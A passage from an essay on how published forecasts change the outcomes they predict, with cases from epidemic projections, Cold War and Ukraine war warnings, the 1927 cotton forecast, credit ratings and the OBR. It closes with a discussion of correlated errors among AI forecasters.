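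Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar later defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that the money was trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. They also write that the CDC had deliberately underplayed the 1918 pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which mentions that pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths second in its list of facts. But they have a point about judging the decision. Something with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, so the absence of a pandemic doesn't by itself show that the decision was wrong.

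Nobody can credit the vaccine with preventing a pandemic, because the virus had almost vanished months before the first injections. Only one person in the country is known to have caught it that autumn without a clear link to pigs.

### An Ebola projection that assumed no extra help

In August 2014, as Ebola spread quickly in West Africa, the CDC's leaders asked the modeller Martin Meltzer how bad the epidemic could get if nobody did more to stop it, and how much extra aid would help, according to the Press Herald. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) published the answers in September in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They projected that without further action, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. They multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave the famous figure of 1.4 million.

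Small differences in the growth rate greatly change a four-month projection. The model estimated that the two countries would have about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, with cases doubling roughly every 20 days. Doubling exactly every 20 days would turn 8,000 cases into about 390,000 by 20 January. The projection of 550,000 implies doubling about every 18 days, and doubling every 30 days would give about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

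They also estimated what would happen if health workers gradually raised the share of patients in treatment units to 70%. If this increase began on 23 September, the epidemic would peak at 1,335 new cases a day. If it began a month later, the peak would be 4,178, about three times as high. This comparison was more useful to governments deciding when to send help than the projected total if nobody helped.

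Most of the attention went to the total. The Columbia Journalism Review criticised reporters for treating the worst case as quite probable, citing a Wall Street Journal video titled "Stopping Ebola from Striking 1.4 Million People". Meltzer and colleagues had written that their higher projections would become "very unlikely" as aid arrived. Peter Piot, who helped discover Ebola, objected to the estimate itself in LSHTM's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014). He said that nobody could predict case numbers four months ahead, that people shouldn't assume their efforts would have no effect, and that the figure wasn't useful unless the CDC had data nobody else had.

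In November, the CDC's director told the Senate that the projections would not come true (Medical Xpress, 2014). West Africa had about 21,000 known Ebola cases by mid-January and a little over 28,000 by the end of the epidemic.

Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization said that Meltzer's projections had "galvanized countries" to do more, according to the Risk and Resilience Hub. That is plausible, but Meltzer and colleagues mention that the US government and international organisations had announced new commitments before the paper was published, so its publication can't have caused those. Officials may have seen the figures earlier, since the CDC's leaders had asked for them in August.

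The projection would probably have been too high even if no more aid had come. Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 modelling studies of the epidemic and found that most forecasts were much too high. Chowell and colleagues (2017) attribute this partly to models that ignored how people change their behaviour when a disease threatens them, and partly to Ebola's spread in clusters. Clustering slows an epidemic with or without foreign help, because infected people soon run out of new contacts to infect.

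### Half a million deaths in Britain

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on Covid-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour, which they described as unlikely. Based on early data from Wuhan, they assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and they tested values from 2.0 to 2.6 (CEBM, *Impact assessment*, 2020).

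The team's estimate for Britain's existing plan mattered more for policy. That plan was to slow the epidemic without stopping it, mainly by isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the old. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that this would halve the deaths, to about 250,000, and that patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. They concluded that the government had to suppress the epidemic by reducing contact across the whole population, possibly until a vaccine arrived.

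On 16 March, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid all non-essential contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown. The White House also issued new guidelines on 16 March, and at the end of the month it showed the public a projection of 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths without measures and 100,000 to 240,000 with them.

According to the British government's page for the report, its modelling had already informed policy "in recent weeks", so the sequence of events alone doesn't show that publishing the report caused the lockdown. Ministers could also see Italy's hospitals overflowing, and other modelling teams were giving them similarly grim advice. The report may well have brought the lockdown forward by some days, but nobody can show that Johnson would have avoided one without it.

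On 25 March, soon after the report appeared, Neil Ferguson told members of parliament that British deaths were unlikely to exceed about 20,000 with the new measures in place. Some commentators took this as a retreat from the report's figure of 510,000, but Ferguson hadn't contradicted himself, because the higher figure assumed no measures and the lower one assumed strict ones. The higher forecast, which his critics attacked, could not be checked because Britain did impose measures. The lower forecast was too optimistic, as Britain had passed 40,000 deaths by early June.

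Other critics examined the computer code, which was old and poorly documented. The team later released a tidied version, and *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing the original tables, with a certificate from an independent check. These rule out a programming accident as the source of the tables, but they don't show that the model's assumptions were right.

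The strongest criticism is of the assumption that people wouldn't change their behaviour. Many were already staying at home before Johnson's order, and more would have done so as deaths rose. The lockdown therefore saved fewer lives than the difference between the projected 510,000 deaths and the actual toll. But the figure of 2.2 million American deaths wasn't absurd. The United States had recorded about a million by May 2022, despite restrictions, widespread voluntary caution and, from December 2020, vaccines.

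### Why the outcome can't score the warning

Each of these projections estimated what would happen if nobody acted, and then people acted. Suppose an agency issues twenty warnings, each giving an 80% chance of a serious outbreak if the government does nothing. The government acts every time, and four outbreaks happen. The record would be the same whether the warnings were right and the government cut the risk from 80% to 20%, preventing about twelve outbreaks, or the risk was 20% all along and the government wasted its money.

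If an auditor ignores the condition when scoring the warnings, they get a Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as always forecasting 50%. A system trained on that record would learn to give lower probabilities in its warnings, even though the earlier warnings may have saved thousands of lives. People would then take fewer precautions, and the results would be unstable, as the theory of fixed points predicts. If the developer instead discards every question whose condition wasn't met, the system gets no feedback on its most important forecasts.

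Forecasters can also use this problem to excuse exaggeration. Twenty-four scientists defended the Ebola models in Nature, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work* (2014) summed up their argument in its headline. That is true of some forecasts, but a forecaster who always exaggerates can say the same after every false alarm. David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health quoted by the Risk and Resilience Hub, objected that an estimate is unscientific to the extent that it is designed to motivate people.

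Researchers can partly test these forecasts by checking short-range predictions, which cover a period before any action has had time to work. Using data up to late August, Meltzer and colleagues overestimated Liberia's reported cases on 9 September by about 9% and slightly underestimated Sierra Leone's on 13 September. These results are respectable, but accuracy over two weeks is weak evidence of accuracy over the next four months.

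Researchers can also score forecasts that assumed roughly the policy the government went on to adopt, as Ferguson's estimate of 20,000 deaths did. A better test is to put the measures people actually took into the original model, change nothing else, and see whether it reproduces what happened. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't reliable about the world without those measures. Passing the test is some reason to trust the model, though it could still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from comparing similar places that acted at different times, but few such places exist when a warning frightens every government into acting at once.

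An AI forecaster that puts the chance of a hospital crisis at 3% should make clear whether that figure already assumes a government response. If it does, a minister who does nothing because the figure is low makes the crisis more likely than 3%.

### The KGB's computer

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared an American surprise attack. Their intelligence services went on alert in 1981 and, under a programme called Operation RYAN, told officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing for war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

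The KGB also had a computer model, known as VRYAN. The main public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. About 200 KGB employees supplied the model with military, economic and political data, weighted according to what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model fixed American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70, but by 1984 the rating had fallen to 45.

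The experts viewed 40 as the critical threshold. If the rating fell below that, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly redacted passage in the review also refers to the Soviet Union launching a pre-emptive attack within weeks of such a fall.

The rating measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, not the probability of war. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so they read a falling rating as a growing danger. But even an accurate rating of 45 would not have been evidence that Ronald Reagan wanted a war. The advisory board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, and it seemed to reduce a confusing situation to science.

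It is much less certain that the model influenced what Soviet leaders did. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, a monthly report from the model. But the board said the effect on the Politburo's thinking was "not clear", and it found no sign that the leaders had based contingency plans on the rating. The computer's location is also in doubt. The board's account places the model in the KGB, but the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, mentions Gordievsky's claim that such a computer was in the Ministry of Defence.

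Historians also disagree about how dangerous the period was. A 1997 study for the CIA concluded that the Soviet alarm was probably genuine rather than propaganda. Nate Jones, who gathered many of the declassified records, thinks the danger was real. Simon Miles, working from the archives of former Soviet allies, argues that the two sides never came close to war in 1983. The dispute is mostly about Soviet fears in general, which had many causes besides a computer. The case is therefore good evidence that a government will build a numerical warning system on a doubtful assumption, but only weak evidence that leaders will follow its warnings.

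The 1983 war scare also shows how a war warning could fulfil itself. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. If American commanders had raised their own alert in response, Soviet officers looking for signs of an attack would have found one. The commanders did nothing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later said that this was the right choice but that they had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them how frightened the Soviet leaders might be.

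American analysts made the opposite mistake to the KGB's. In two estimates in 1984, they said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The board thought they should have given each explanation, genuine fear or a bluff, a rough probability and also considered the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that the fear was genuine. If ignoring genuine fear would do 100 units of harm and taking a bluff seriously would do 5, then ignoring the fear would do 10 units of harm on average and taking it seriously would do 4.5, so NATO should have run its exercises as if the fear were genuine, even though a bluff was more likely.

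### Public warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, American officials made public an unusual amount of secret intelligence, including an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. They hoped to deter Vladimir Putin, expose in advance any false excuse for war and give allies time to prepare sanctions. They gave no official probability. In late January 2022, President Joe Biden told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that an invasion in February was a "distinct possibility". On 18 February, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

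Zelensky complained on 28 January that the warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy. The Ukrainian currency had weakened, and investors were pulling out. In mid-February the airline KLM stopped flying to Ukraine, and David Arakhamia, who led Zelensky's party in parliament, put the cost of the "hysteria" at $2 to $3 billion a month. Some of this harm came from the Russian troops rather than the warnings, since investors could see the satellite photographs too, but nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

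Russia invaded on 24 February. The warnings had been right but had not deterred Putin. In August, Zelensky still defended his public calm in an interview with the Washington Post. He said that if he had warned Ukrainians openly from the previous October, the country would have lost $7 billion a month, and Russia would have conquered it in three days because so many people would have fled. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and other Ukrainians replied that families near the border could have used the time to leave.

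Zelensky's complaint raises the question of whether an accurate warning is worth issuing. In an invented example, a warning costs a country $3 billion a month for four months, or $12 billion in total, and an invasion would do $500 billion of damage. If the warning raises the chance of deterring the invasion by 2 percentage points, it saves $10 billion on average, so deterrence alone would not justify it. If it raises the chance by 5 points, it saves $25 billion, about twice its cost. Even when the forecast is correct, the warning's value depends on how the adversary reacts and how well people use the time. The cost may also fall on a different country from the one that issues the warning.

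We can check the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine only because the warning didn't prevent the invasion. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council on 17 February 2022 that he would gladly accept criticism if Russia changed course and proved the predictions wrong. If Putin had withdrawn his troops, many people would have remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and concluded that American intelligence had failed again. News reports had named 16 February as a likely date for the attack, and when no attack came that day, sceptics treated the warning as a false alarm. The date may have been wrong from the start, or Russia may have changed its plans in response to the reports.

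The Americans were much less accurate about what would follow. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Governments that had trusted the United States about the invasion had some reason to trust this forecast too, and expecting Ukraine to lose quickly was a reason not to send it heavy weapons. Ukraine's resistance kept Kyiv from falling and showed within days that the forecast was wrong, but a less determined army might have collapsed partly because its allies expected it to.

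### When the adversary reads the forecast

Epidemic warnings tend to make the outcomes they predict less likely, because almost everyone who hears them wants to limit the disease. People avoid infection, governments add hospital beds, and the virus can't react to the forecast. A warning can also make an epidemic worse, such as when frightened people flee an infected city and take the disease with them. But a health agency can usually assume that publishing a high figure will reduce the danger, even if it can't say by how much.

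A war forecaster often can't tell whether publishing a forecast will raise or lower the risk of war. Suppose the chance of an attack is 20% without a published forecast, and that publishing a forecast of 60% would lead the threatened country to mobilise. If its neighbour hopes for an easy conquest, mobilisation might cut the chance to 10%. If the neighbour fears being attacked, mobilisation might look like the start of an attack and raise the chance to 40%. A forecaster who thinks both motives equally likely should expect publication to raise the risk to 25%.

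The American warnings in 2022 made most sense if Putin was an opportunist who might be deterred by losing the element of surprise. The KGB assumed the same about Reagan, and the danger in 1983 came largely from each side failing to see that the other might be afraid. An AI forecaster would have to judge whether an adversary was opportunistic or afraid, usually from evidence that the adversary had tried to hide or distort.

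Secrecy gave governments some control over these effects in the past. The KGB's rating went to a few Soviet leaders, and American officials chose what to release and when. Now anyone, including the two governments involved, can buy an AI's estimate of the chance of war for a few dollars. If a widely trusted system raises its estimate from 20% to 60%, each government sees the change, knows that the other has seen it, and has to consider whether the other will now strike first.

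## Economic forecasts and credit ratings with official standing

Traders who see an official price forecast have to guess how other traders will react to it, as governments do with each other when they see the same estimate of the chance of war. Economic forecasts can also have legal consequences, which war warnings rarely have. American law once banned one kind of official forecast and required many investors to follow another, and British law gives a single forecaster a central role in every Budget.

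### The cotton forecast of 1927

Raw cotton rose from about 17 cents a pound on 1 August 1927 to over 23 cents on 8 September, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Monthly Review of Credit and Business Conditions* (1927). The US Department of Agriculture expected a crop of 12.7 million bales, over five million fewer than the year before. On 15 September the department ended a routine cotton report by forecasting that, if the crop estimate proved right and supply affected prices as it had in the past, "it is likely that prices will decline the next few months." *Time* reported a near-panic on the cotton exchanges.

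*Cotton Price Forecast Ruled Against* (1927), a set of Associated Press stories in a Texas newspaper, reported that cotton fell by 1.6 cents a pound, or $8 on a 500-pound bale, after the report came out. The governor of Texas wired President Calvin Coolidge to protest, and the agriculture commissioners of five southern states denounced the Department of Agriculture. *Time* compared the agriculture secretary, William Jardine, to someone who makes a sound near a nervous friend and is accused of doing it on purpose.

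Prices had already been falling for a week when the forecast appeared. By the middle of the day on 16 September, New Orleans prices were at least $17.50 a bale below their peak. The sudden fall after publication and a further drop of up to $2.75 on the 16th together account for less than $11 of this, so prices must have fallen by at least $6 or so before the forecast appeared.

Jardine also pointed out that the department had made the same forecast on 15 August, more than three weeks before the price peaked. If the forecast alone could make the market fall, it should have done so the first time. But the department cut its crop estimate by 800,000 bales in between, and the prospect of a smaller crop could have hidden any effect of the August forecast.

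A bigger crop doesn't explain the fall either. The Sun (Auckland)'s *Smaller Cotton Crop* (1927) reported the department's December estimate of 12.8 million bales, almost the same as in September. Most likely, prices had risen too far over the summer, as the department's economists evidently believed, and their statement accelerated the decline. It probably caused much of the sudden break but not much of the earlier fall.

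Jardine dropped the price forecasts the day after the report. His officials still thought them useful to farmers, but feared that speculators would misuse them until the public understood them better. In January 1928 a House committee considered a bill to stop officials from giving opinions on the future price of any crop (U.S. Congress, *Prohibit crop price predictions by Government officials or employees*, 1928). A Senate inquiry into the fall in cotton prices filled more than 1,500 pages of hearings. In June 1929 Congress passed a law that banned price predictions in all government publications, but only for cotton. The law applied to any official who authorised such a prediction (U.S. Code, 2004).

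The ban lasted until 2008. Townsend (1987), in *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*, writes that Congress believed the forecast had caused the fall. He also examined forecasts that the department had made privately since 1964, and found them about as accurate as the futures market, where traders agree on prices for later delivery. Publishing them would have given traders little new information. If the same was true in 1927, traders were reacting mostly to the forecast's official source rather than to new information in it.

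The law stopped the USDA from publishing cotton price forecasts but not from making them. The USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market* explains that a department committee went on estimating cotton prices every month, while the department published price forecasts for 24 other commodities. Growers couldn't see the cotton estimates but lost little, because they could look at futures prices instead. People who want to know the chance of an epidemic often have no such substitute.

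Official forecasters may also have become more timid. Ferris (2010), in *The USDA/Land Grant Extension Outlook Program*, describes complaints in 1931 that the department's farm reports had become too vague to use. The American Farm Economic Association asked the department to resume publishing its best judgement of the market. The cotton law may have encouraged this caution, although the difficulty of forecasting farm prices in the Depression would have made forecasters cautious anyway.

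### Britain's National Plan

In September 1965 the British government published a growth figure partly in the hope that people would make it come true. The National Plan, issued by the Department of Economic Affairs under George Brown, had output growing by 25% between 1964 and 1970, or about 3.8% a year. Brown and his economists thought that British firms invested too little because they expected slow growth, and that low investment then kept growth slow. They reasoned that if every firm expected 3.8% growth, each would build the factories needed to achieve it.

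The department had asked each industry how much it would produce and invest, and how many workers it would need, if the economy grew by 25%. The department had supplied the 25% itself, and a firm could fill in the form without believing the economy would grow that much. The replies still made the plan look like a detailed forecast built up from what businesses knew.

Belief would also have had to be extremely powerful. Suppose growth would be 2.8% a year without a plan, and every extra point in the published figure encourages enough investment to add 0.3 points. Publishing $g$ then produces growth of

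$$R(g) = 2.8 + 0.3\,(g - 2.8).$$

Publishing a forecast of 3.8% raises growth to 3.1%, which is helpful but leaves the forecast wrong. The only accurate forecast is 2.8%. For a forecast of 3.8% to come true, the extra percentage point over 2.8% would have to add a full point of growth.

The plan failed because of the balance of payments. Faster growth meant more imports, and the government was committed to holding the pound at $2.80. After a run on the pound in July 1966, ten months after Brown announced the target, the government cut spending, raised taxes and froze wages and prices, which ended any serious attempt to reach it. The government still had to devalue the pound in November 1967, and growth over the six years fell well short of 25%.

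Unlike depositors in a bank run, British manufacturers couldn't make the forecast come true by believing it, because faster growth required foreign currency that belief didn't produce. They had also watched earlier governments cut booms short to protect the pound, so they had good reason to doubt a forecast that depended on ministers behaving differently. It is hard to tell how much investment the plan encouraged before July 1966, but its official standing clearly wasn't enough to make the forecast come true.

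### Credit ratings that investors had to use

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a grade rather than a probability. Grades run from AAA for the safest debt down through BBB to "junk". Ratings began as private publications for investors. In 1936 an American bank regulator used them to decide which bonds were too speculative for banks to buy, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission started using the grades of approved agencies to set how much capital brokers needed. Rules for insurers, pension funds and money-market funds came to rely on them too.

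Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and it is expensive. Under American rules from 2001, a bank typically needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans. If it sold the loans and bought an AAA security backed by similar ones, it needed only $1.60. The requirement was $8 for a BBB security and $16 for one rated BB, a grade lower. A bank that swapped its loans for the AAA security needed $2.40 less capital, even if it privately thought the rating too generous.

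The rating agencies badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Ordinarily, some investors would have been too optimistic about these securities and others too pessimistic, but the capital rules encouraged banks to hold them based on the same mistaken ratings.

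The rules then made many investors react to a downgrade at the same time. When an agency cut a security from AAA to BBB, a bank holding it needed five times as much capital against it. A bank without spare capital had to raise more or sell assets, often while other banks were selling for the same reason. Their sales pushed prices down, which caused losses for investors who valued similar securities at market prices, and some of those investors then had to sell as well.

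Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad found good evidence of forced selling in a 2011 study of American insurers and corporate bonds. When agencies downgraded a bond to junk, insurers with little spare capital were more likely to sell it. Prices dropped below what the bond seemed to be worth and later recovered, whereas a fall caused only by bad news about the borrower should have lasted. But the study covered fairly calm years for corporate bonds. Mortgage securities in 2008 were losing value mainly because homeowners were defaulting, and nobody can say exactly how much forced selling added to the losses.

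Private contracts worked the same way. The insurance company AIG had promised its trading partners more collateral if rating agencies downgraded it. The agencies did so on 15 September 2008, the partners demanded billions of dollars, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. AIG was already in serious trouble, but its contracts meant that the agencies' doubts about whether it could pay obliged it to hand over collateral immediately.

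The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other tests of creditworthiness. Banking regulators made most of the changes in 2012 and 2013. Banks now have to judge for themselves whether a borrower has an adequate capacity to repay, and formulas determine how much capital they must hold against mortgage securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing references to ratings in 2023.

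The three largest agencies still issue more than nine tenths of American credit ratings, and investment funds and loan contracts keep using them because they are widely recognised. A 2015 study by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act and found that the later ratings were lower, gave more false warnings and gave investors less information. But the Act also made it easier to sue the agencies, and the study can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing ratings from federal rules.

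From 2009, state insurance regulators replaced credit ratings with loss estimates from the investment firm Pimco when setting capital requirements for insurers' mortgage securities. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found that insurers then needed much less capital for these securities, largely because the new rules made them cover expected losses with little extra for worse-than-expected ones. The change also left regulators relying on one firm instead of a few agencies. Pimco's estimates may well have been better than the ratings, but any error in them would distort every insurer's capital requirements in the same way.

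### The Office for Budget Responsibility

George Osborne created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 because he thought chancellors couldn't be trusted to forecast the results of their own policies. Until then the Treasury had produced the official forecasts, and a chancellor who wanted to spend more had a reason to forecast higher growth. The OBR now forecasts the economy and the public finances, and judges whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal rules.

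Under the main fiscal rule in 2025, tax revenue had to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had left a margin of £9.9 billion, about a third of what chancellors had typically kept since 2010. By March 2025, higher interest rates and weaker growth had turned that margin into a forecast shortfall of £4.1 billion. Reeves announced cuts to welfare and other spending that, with some smaller measures, restored the margin to exactly £9.9 billion. The OBR had judged that the first version of the welfare cuts would save less than ministers had hoped, and ministers added more cuts within days.

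The OBR put the chance of meeting the rule after the government's changes at 54%. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve, that implies a standard error of about £100 billion, and a forecast shortfall of £4.1 billion corresponds to a 48% chance. On these figures, the government had changed disabled people's benefits to raise the chance of meeting the target from 48% to 54%, when the target was more than four years away. It dropped a large part of the cuts that summer after its own MPs rebelled.

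In the autumn, the OBR lowered its forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, which it expected to cost £16 billion in revenue by 2029–30. Newspapers spent weeks discussing the tax rises that would follow. Higher forecasts for wages and prices offset most of that loss, and the OBR later disclosed that its last forecast before accounting for new policies had shown a margin of £4.2 billion. Reeves still raised taxes by about £26 billion a year, partly to fund new spending and partly to increase the margin to £21.7 billion. Critics accused her, with some justification, of exaggerating the problem, and her defenders reasonably replied that £4.2 billion was far too little to rely on.

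The forecast also assumes that governments will do what they have announced, because Parliament requires the OBR to base it on stated policy. For years the OBR had to count revenue from planned fuel duty rises that chancellors cancelled every time. Ministers can therefore improve the forecast by making promises for later years that few people expect to be kept.

None of this shows that ministers should go back to making their own forecasts. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds, pension funds had to sell more to meet demands for collateral, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy. The size of the tax cuts and the fragility of the pension funds contributed to the crisis, and the missing forecast gave investors one more reason to doubt that the plans were affordable. Parliament passed a law in 2024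 to ensure that the OBR examines any package of that size.

The better criticism is of the rule that turns the forecast into a pass or a fail. In 2025 the International Monetary Fund suggested paying less attention to the exact margin by which the government meets its rules, or having the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) judge them only once a year. The government chose once a year, so the OBR's March 2026 forecast did not include a formal verdict on the rules. That removed one occasion for hurried cuts, although anyone could still work out the margin from the published figures. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research body, has argued for judging the public finances on several measures instead of one. Chancellors can also help without changing any rule, by taxing more or spending less to create a larger margin.

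### What would carry over to AI forecasts

AI forecasters don't have the OBR's legal standing, but credit ratings had none at first either. Regulators adopted ratings because they needed a simple test of risk and the agencies had already published one. A ministry deciding when to release emergency funds also needs a simple test, and an AI's probability is cheap, precise and available for almost any question. A forecast can also influence people without legal force, as the cotton report did even though it obliged no one to sell. Official backing doesn't guarantee success, since the National Plan had a government department behind it and still failed. Legal force mainly affects people who disagree with a forecast or rating. A trader who disagreed with the cotton forecast could buy, but a bank that disagreed with a downgrade still had to find the extra capital.

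Societies should find it easier to avoid depending on a single AI source than on a single fiscal forecaster, because several companies sell AI forecasts and a second opinion costs a few dollars. But institutions tend to want one official answer. Insurance regulators could have asked five firms to estimate mortgage losses, but they chose one because five answers would have left them arguing about which to use. Using several sources also gives little protection if they all make the same mistake, as the big rating agencies did.

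The problems caused by thresholds carry over most easily to AI forecasts, and AI could make them worse. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) normally forecasts twice a year, and rating agencies try not to change a grade over every piece of news. An AI forecaster can produce a new number every hour, and some of the changes will be noise. Suppose an emergency plan starts when the forecast chance of an epidemic reaches 20%. Suppose also that the real chance stays at 18% all year, and each week's forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In any one week, the forecast has about a 16% chance of reaching 20%. If the errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of reaching 20% at least once within ten weeks and is almost certain to do so within a year.

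An ordinary forecasting error hardly matters if starting the plan means printing some leaflets, but if it means closing a border, the government will almost certainly close it because of such an error. The government could instead require the forecast to stay above 20% for a month, or release money gradually as the probability rises, so that a move from 19% to 21% would change spending only slightly. Banks facing a downgrade had neither option, because the rules tied their capital to the letter grade.

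## Whether shared models make everyone wrong together

Rival AI forecasters could all make the same mistake, as the big credit rating agencies did, because their models are trained on much the same text and use much the same news. If their errors are alike, consulting five of them will make people more confident but not much more accurate.

### Why some errors cancel

Averaging two forecasts cancels some of the error when one is too high and the other too low, but not when both are too high. The error correlation, $r$, measures how much two forecasters tend to miss on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

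Suppose $n$ forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average out to zero over many questions, and each one's average squared error is $\sigma^2$. The average of their forecasts then has a squared error of

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

The first term on the left comes from each forecaster's own error, and the second from the overlap between each pair. If the forecasters were independent, $m$ of them would have a squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

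$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten forecasters with an error correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.3. Adding more forecasters barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the error correlation. If each forecaster typically misses a party's vote share by 5 points, the average of ten independent forecasters misses by about 1.6 points, compared with 4.5 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.77.

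Forecasts built by separate human teams also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models that research teams contributed to a shared Covid-19 forecasting project. Combining the models improved accuracy by 34%, but would have improved it by 97% if they had been unbiased and independent. Many of the models belonged to a few families, and the errors of models in the same family had correlations above 0.95.

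### Three models with similar mistakes

An epistemic monoculture exists when most people's beliefs rest on a few sources that share the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for one by giving 568 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had already resolved to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each question, the models saw the title and background and had to reply with a single number.

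All three models put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 points on average. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some questions dated from as early as 2019, and the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro therefore removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation hardly changed.

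The models were 2024-era systems without search tools and were prompted not to explain their reasoning. Their Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 were far worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.084. Today's best systems make smaller mistakes, but those mistakes could still be similar across systems.

The bigger difficulty is that Spiro measured errors against outcomes, which depend partly on luck. If the real chance of an event is $q$, the forecast is $p$ and the outcome is $o$ (1 or 0), then

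$$p - o = (p - q) + (q - o).$$

A forecaster's error combines their own mistake about the real chance with luck, which is the same for everyone who answered the question. Two perfect forecasters would therefore have an error correlation of 1. Suppose two good forecasters judge fifty-fifty events and each typically misses the real chance by 10 points, in unrelated directions. Their errors against the outcomes have a correlation of $0.25/(0.25 + 0.01)$, or 0.96. By the formula, ten such forecasters would count as barely more than one, although averaging their forecasts would remove nine tenths of the squared error that comes from their own mistakes.

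Luck can't account for much more than 0.084 of the models' errors, because the Metaculus crowd's score of 0.084 also includes the crowd's own mistakes. Subtracting the full 0.084 as a rough correction leaves a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between the models' own mistakes. Three models would then count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, so consulting three companies instead of one would still add little. Spiro says error correlations between people are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an earlier study. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions at the same time.

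### Whether the errors spread to people

Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. For the 179 suitable questions open when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but the crowd and the models both tended towards the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way to the models' answers, which could easily be chance.

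This is weak evidence that people aren't copying AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Nobody could have consulted these models in February 2023, because they weren't out yet, and the comparison ended about two months after ChatGPT appeared. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled and have more reason to think for themselves than most people who ask a chatbot about a war.

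Spiro's last study compared how people's and models' errors varied by subject, using 259 questions in five categories. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both people and models overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 points. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training text. If so, an AI's second opinion may seem neutral but share the biases of the person asking for it.

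That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions, and a few surprising failures among them would have made both people and models look over-optimistic. After ChatGPT's release the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce, but with only five categories the change could easily have been chance.

### Questions with known answers

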